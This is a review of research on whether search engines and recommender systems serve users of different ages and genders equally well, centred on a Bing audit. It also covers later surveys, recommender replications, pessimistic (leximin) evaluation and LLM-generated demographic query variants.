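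Even Google and Bing had some connection. That year, Google accused Microsoft of copying its results. According to ITPro's *Microsoft and Google squabble over copy claims*, Google's engineers planted artificial results for made-up queries, clicked on them, and saw them appear in Bing within a couple of weeks. Microsoft replied that clicks from users who had agreed to share their data were one of many inputs to its rankings. A ranking system has little data besides clicks for a made-up query, so the experiment does not show how much Google influenced Bing's results for ordinary searches.

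The two audits also used different rules, and their data came from periods more than four years apart. Applying the click-only rule to Bing's logs would have made the comparison cleaner, but the researchers do not report doing so.

The agreement between the two engines is stronger evidence for differences in habits if the engines are unlikely to share a weakness. Suppose differences in habits would produce the same trend on a second engine 90% of the time, and poor service to younger people on the first engine would be accompanied by the same trend on the second 60% of the time. Someone who initially thought the two explanations equally likely should then put the chance that habits are responsible at 60%. If the engines shared a weakness only 10% of the time, that chance would be 90%.

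## How later research used and judged the study

By April 2026, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 54 citations of the audit. Ekstrand and colleagues, in a survey of fairness in search and recommendation, and Neophytou and colleagues, in a study of recommender systems, cite it as evidence that a service can work better for some groups of users than for others. Both misreport it slightly. Neophytou and colleagues write that the quality of results varied by gender as well as age. Ekstrand and colleagues write that the raw metrics differed between men and women, and that matching reduced this difference almost to zero, but the raw metrics showed no visible gender gap. The survey's error is surprising because Fernando Diaz co-wrote both the survey and the audit.

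The survey also discusses only one of the audit's three methods, context matching. It reports that the age gap nearly vanished among matched searches, but not that the gap reappeared in the multilevel model.

### Disparate effectiveness and its remedies

Ekstrand and colleagues use the term *disparate effectiveness* for the general problem of a system working better for some groups of users than for others. The established term, "disparate impact", comes from American discrimination law and suits systems that make decisions about people, such as whether to give them a loan. A search engine doesn't make a decision about the person searching, so they thought the problem needed its own name.

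They list several possible causes, and each seems to call for a different response. If a system has too little data from young people, it needs more. If young and old people want different things from the same query, the system could tailor results to age. If young people ask harder questions, engineers could improve the results for those questions. And if the metric lacks measurement invariance, meaning it doesn't measure satisfaction the same way in each group, the search engine may need no repair.

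Ekstrand and colleagues advise caution about training a system with a penalty for any difference between groups' scores, because the system can reduce the penalty by giving the better-served group worse results. With loans or places in a ranking, giving more to one person can leave less for another. But in search, a 20-year-old's bad results are not usually caused by a 60-year-old's good ones, so making the 60-year-old's results worse helps neither of them. They recommend finding out which queries the under-served group asks more often and giving those priority.

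In the audit, tail queries made up 39% of younger users' queries and 30% of older users'. If engineers raised the success rate on these queries by 10 percentage points for everyone, the overall success rate would rise by 3.9 points for younger users and 3.0 points for older users, which would narrow the gap between them.

Engineers would need more detail than the audit published, however, such as a list of the queries on which younger users did worst.

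### Similar studies of recommender systems

Michael Ekstrand, the survey's lead author, had also led a 2018 study of the same question in recommender systems. The researchers used film ratings from the website MovieLens and listening records from Last.fm to test algorithms that predict what people will like from the choices of people with similar tastes. Accuracy differed between men and women, and in some cases between age groups, though not always in the same direction. The amount of data the system had on each user did not explain the differences. But when the researchers resampled the training data to contain equal numbers of men and women, the gender gap shrank substantially.

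Neophytou and colleagues reproduced this study with two of its datasets. The Last.fm data covered about 359,000 listeners, of whom 67% were male, 24% were female, and the rest had no stated gender. The MovieLens data contained a million ratings from 6,040 people who joined the site in 2000. For each test user, the researchers hid 20% of the artists or films the person had chosen, trained the system on the rest, and checked how highly it ranked the hidden ones.

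Their main measure was NDCG, which is higher when relevant items appear nearer the top of a list. By this measure, men got better recommendations than women on both datasets, but on Last.fm the difference was not significant on either of the two other measures they tried.

The 2018 study had used age brackets of uneven width, some containing very few people. When Neophytou and colleagues divided Last.fm's listeners into seven brackets of roughly equal size, they found that accuracy fell gradually with age, a trend that had not appeared in the 2018 study.

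This is the opposite of the trend on Bing, where older users had the better scores. One possible explanation is that systems work best for the people who supply most of their data. In the audit's sample of Bing users, 45% were between 55 and 74, while Last.fm's listeners were mostly young adults. The explanation also fits the results for gender, since men greatly outnumbered women on Last.fm but made up only 51% of the Bing sample. The resampling experiment supports it too. However, accuracy on Last.fm seems to have been no worse for listeners under 19, even though listeners were most concentrated between the ages of 19 and 24. A few datasets that measure different things are also weak evidence for a general rule.

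The recommender studies avoid some of the audit's problems. They don't use dwell time or reformulations, so slow reading cannot affect the scores. But they measure whether a system can recover choices people have already made, which is different from satisfaction. If a system recommends an unfamiliar band that a listener would have loved, the recommendation counts as a mistake. Ekstrand and colleagues describe the disconnect between such offline accuracy scores and users' satisfaction as well known.

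The greatest advantage of the data Neophytou and colleagues used is that they are public. The researchers could change the age brackets and see how the results changed. Nobody outside Microsoft can rerun the audit with different choices, for example by restoring the users whose predicted age did not match their stated age.

### Audits by insiders and outsiders

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (Bandy, 2021) reviewed 62 audits of algorithms, 25 of them about search. It did not include or cite the Bing audit.

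It is not clear why Bandy's review omits the Bing audit. Bandy looked for empirical studies of harmful behaviour by systems in public use, and counted worse treatment by age or gender as a harm, so the audit seems to qualify. Bandy favoured audits that make companies accountable to the public, but did not exclude companies' audits of themselves, since the review includes a study by LinkedIn's own engineers. The Bing paper contains the phrase "algorithmic auditing", which was one of the search terms, but the search may still have missed it. Bandy may instead have excluded it as a paper about methods, which was the reason for excluding 16 of the 123 papers that reached the last stage of screening.

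Without the Bing audit, the review contains little about whether search engines serve all searchers equally well. Its five audits of discrimination in search all concern the people who appear in the results: black women and girls in Google's web results, women in its image results, and workers or job candidates on hiring sites. Audits of these kinds would not show whether a search engine works badly for some of its users, such as teenagers.

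The LinkedIn study also shows that internal auditors, unlike external ones, can change the system they audit. The researchers found that only 50% of searches for job candidates returned results that were representative by gender. They built a new ranking method that raised the figure to 95%, and LinkedIn adopted it worldwide. Mehrotra and colleagues report no change to Bing as a result of their audit.

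A company that audits itself decides what to measure and what to publish, and Microsoft's researchers did not publish the original values of their metrics. Companies may also be less willing to publish audits with bad results, in which case published audits would show better results than the average audit.

Outsiders can send identical queries from different accounts and compare the results pages. This would test for differences in the results themselves, which context matching excluded by requiring identical results. One audit in Bandy's review did this for Google users with their own accounts and in private browsing windows, and found negligible differences. But identical pages can still suit one group better than another, and outsiders cannot see what most people do after the page loads. Even with the Comscore data, Mehrotra and colleagues could only count clicks when they audited a competitor.

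Researchers could instead recruit people to rate search results. In another study that Bandy describes, 30 people rated the relevance of Google's results for searches that public officials might make at work, and the researchers estimated that personalization had removed up to 20% of the relevant results. An audit by age would need more people, but not millions. If 80% of older users' searches succeed and 77% of younger users' do, a study with about 2,900 independent searches from each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

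Nobody appears to have published a repetition of the 2017 audit, on Bing or on any other search engine.

### Checking the metrics against users' own judgements

Jacobs and Wallach do not cite the audit, although Wallach worked on it, but they describe tests that would have strengthened it.

One of their examples is software that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It estimated patients' needs from their expected costs. Other researchers compared black and white patients with the same expected costs and found that the black patients were less healthy. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less for the same level of need, and the software underestimated their needs.

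The equivalent test for Bing would be to ask a sample of users, just after a search, whether they had found what they wanted. Suppose that among searches with a graded utility of 0.5, 80% of younger users say yes but only 70% of older users do. Graded utility would then overstate older users' satisfaction relative to younger users', and the researchers could estimate the error and correct for it. But with 32 million impressions and only 2,000 survey answers, nearly all of the uncertainty in the corrected result would come from the survey.

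Surveys can also mislead, because people who answer them may differ from those who don't, and one age group may rate the same experience more generously than another. But these errors have different causes from errors in clicks and dwell times, so a result would be more credible if both methods supported it.

Jacobs and Wallach warn against relying on agreement between measures that share a flaw. Their example is COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Its scores would probably agree with those of other programs that treat arrests as a record of crime, but all of them would miss crimes that did not lead to an arrest. The same warning applies to the audit. Mehrotra and colleagues argued that a trend found by all three of their methods must be genuine, even if it did not reflect satisfaction. But the methods all use the same few metrics, and those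 metrics overlap. Every successful click is also a page click, and graded utility and successful click count both depend on dwell time. An error in one metric could therefore appear in several results and be mistaken for confirmation.

Jacobs and Wallach also prefer people's own statements about characteristics such as race and gender, and consider it risky to infer these characteristics from other data. The audit's filter on predicted age and gender goes against this advice. At the least, the researchers could have reported the results with and without the users the filter removed.

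Mehrotra and colleagues ended their paper by calling for metrics that demographics do not distort and that do not require costly user feedback. Showing that demographics do not distort a metric would probably still require at least some feedback.

### Judging a system by its worst-served users

Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, starts from the librarians' principle of equal access to information, which also motivated the audit, although he does not cite that study. He argues that average scores fit this principle poorly because good results for some people can offset failures for others.

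Suppose one system scores 1, 0 and 0 for three users, and another scores 0.3 for each. The first has the higher average (0.33 against 0.30), but it scores 0 for two users. A rule that Diaz takes from the philosopher John Rawls favours the second system because its lowest score is higher.

The worst result is often zero for every system. When Diaz applied the rule to entries in a 2021 search competition, 83% of them tied. He therefore recommends a refinement called *leximin*, which compares the systems' worst scores, then their second-worst if those are equal, and so on until the scores differ. Leximin rankings often differed from rankings by average score. In one of his comparisons, a system ranked 6th by average score was 36th under leximin.

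This approach does not require data on anyone's age or gender. Using it on Bing would have avoided both the inaccurate labels and the filter meant to correct them. It could also protect people who are badly served for reasons that no demographic category captures, such as having an unusual hobby.

Leximin, however, compares two systems on the same set of requests, so Microsoft could use it to choose between two versions of Bing, but not to learn whether the current version serves young people worse. It also requires accurate scores. Diaz's scores came from human judgements of which results were relevant. Scores based on clicks would wrongly count people who read the answer on the results page and left satisfied, without clicking, among the worst-served users.

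On most of the audit's metrics, leximin would also rank systems much as the average does. Diaz notes that the two rankings are identical when scores can take only two values, as reformulation does for a single search. They would differ little on successful click count if most searches end with zero or one successful click. Of the four metrics, graded utility is where they could differ most.

### Queries written for simulated users

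Without observing any real searchers, Alaofi, Ferro and colleagues (2025) tested whether search systems work equally well for different kinds of people in *Demographically-Inspired Query Variants Using an LLM*. They held the information need fixed and varied the wording of the query, whereas context matching held the query fixed. They cite Diaz's argument but not the audit.

The researchers took 129 queries from the 2021 and 2022 rounds of a search competition and used the language model GPT-4 to rewrite each one as different people might. The profiles included a child, a senior, a novice, an expert and a non-native speaker of English, along with more detailed characters such as "Emily the scientist" and "Noah the curious child". The researchers ran the resulting queries, about 7,000 in all, on 15 search systems and used a newer model, GPT-4o, to rate the relevance of the results. Its ratings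 agreed with those of human judges about as closely as human judges had agreed with one another in earlier studies.

One original query asked what to do if antibiotics cause nausea. Noah's version was "How can I feel better if medicine for sickness makes me throw up?" On a system that compares meanings instead of matching keywords, the original scored 0.35, Noah's version 0.10, and Emily's 0.51.

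This pattern was fairly general. Queries written for children, novices and non-native speakers did significantly worse than the originals, and those for children did worst of all. In the 2022 data, queries written for seniors did significantly better than the originals. The researchers put less weight on the 2021 data because the document collection seemed to favour the original queries. The choice of system made little difference to these inequalities. The interaction between system and user profile had an effect size of only 0.01 to 0.02, and the researchers count anything up to 0.06 as small.

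The results for children and seniors point in the same direction as those for Bing, and the scores do not depend on clicks or reading speed. This gives some support to the idea that younger people get worse results because of how they word their queries. The audit could not have detected such an effect because all three of its methods take the query as given.

The support is weak, though, because GPT-4 wrote the queries from descriptions of each group. The description of the child called for spelling mistakes, which make search systems perform much worse. Pairs of people checked a sample of the queries, and in a third of the child's queries at least one of them thought the meaning had changed. Since GPT-4o judged results against the original need, some of the child's low scores may come from queries that no longer expressed that need. The checkers also judged whether a query sounded like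 a child or a senior, which tests whether GPT-4's queries match people's expectations of those groups. Alaofi and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show how real children or seniors search.

The method also cannot measure satisfaction, because it applied one standard of relevance to everyone. A technical article on the side effects of antibiotics would count as equally good for Emily and for Noah. A real child might click on the article and spend more than 30 seconds trying and failing to understand it. The audit would have counted that as a successful click, and the simulation would have counted the article as relevant.
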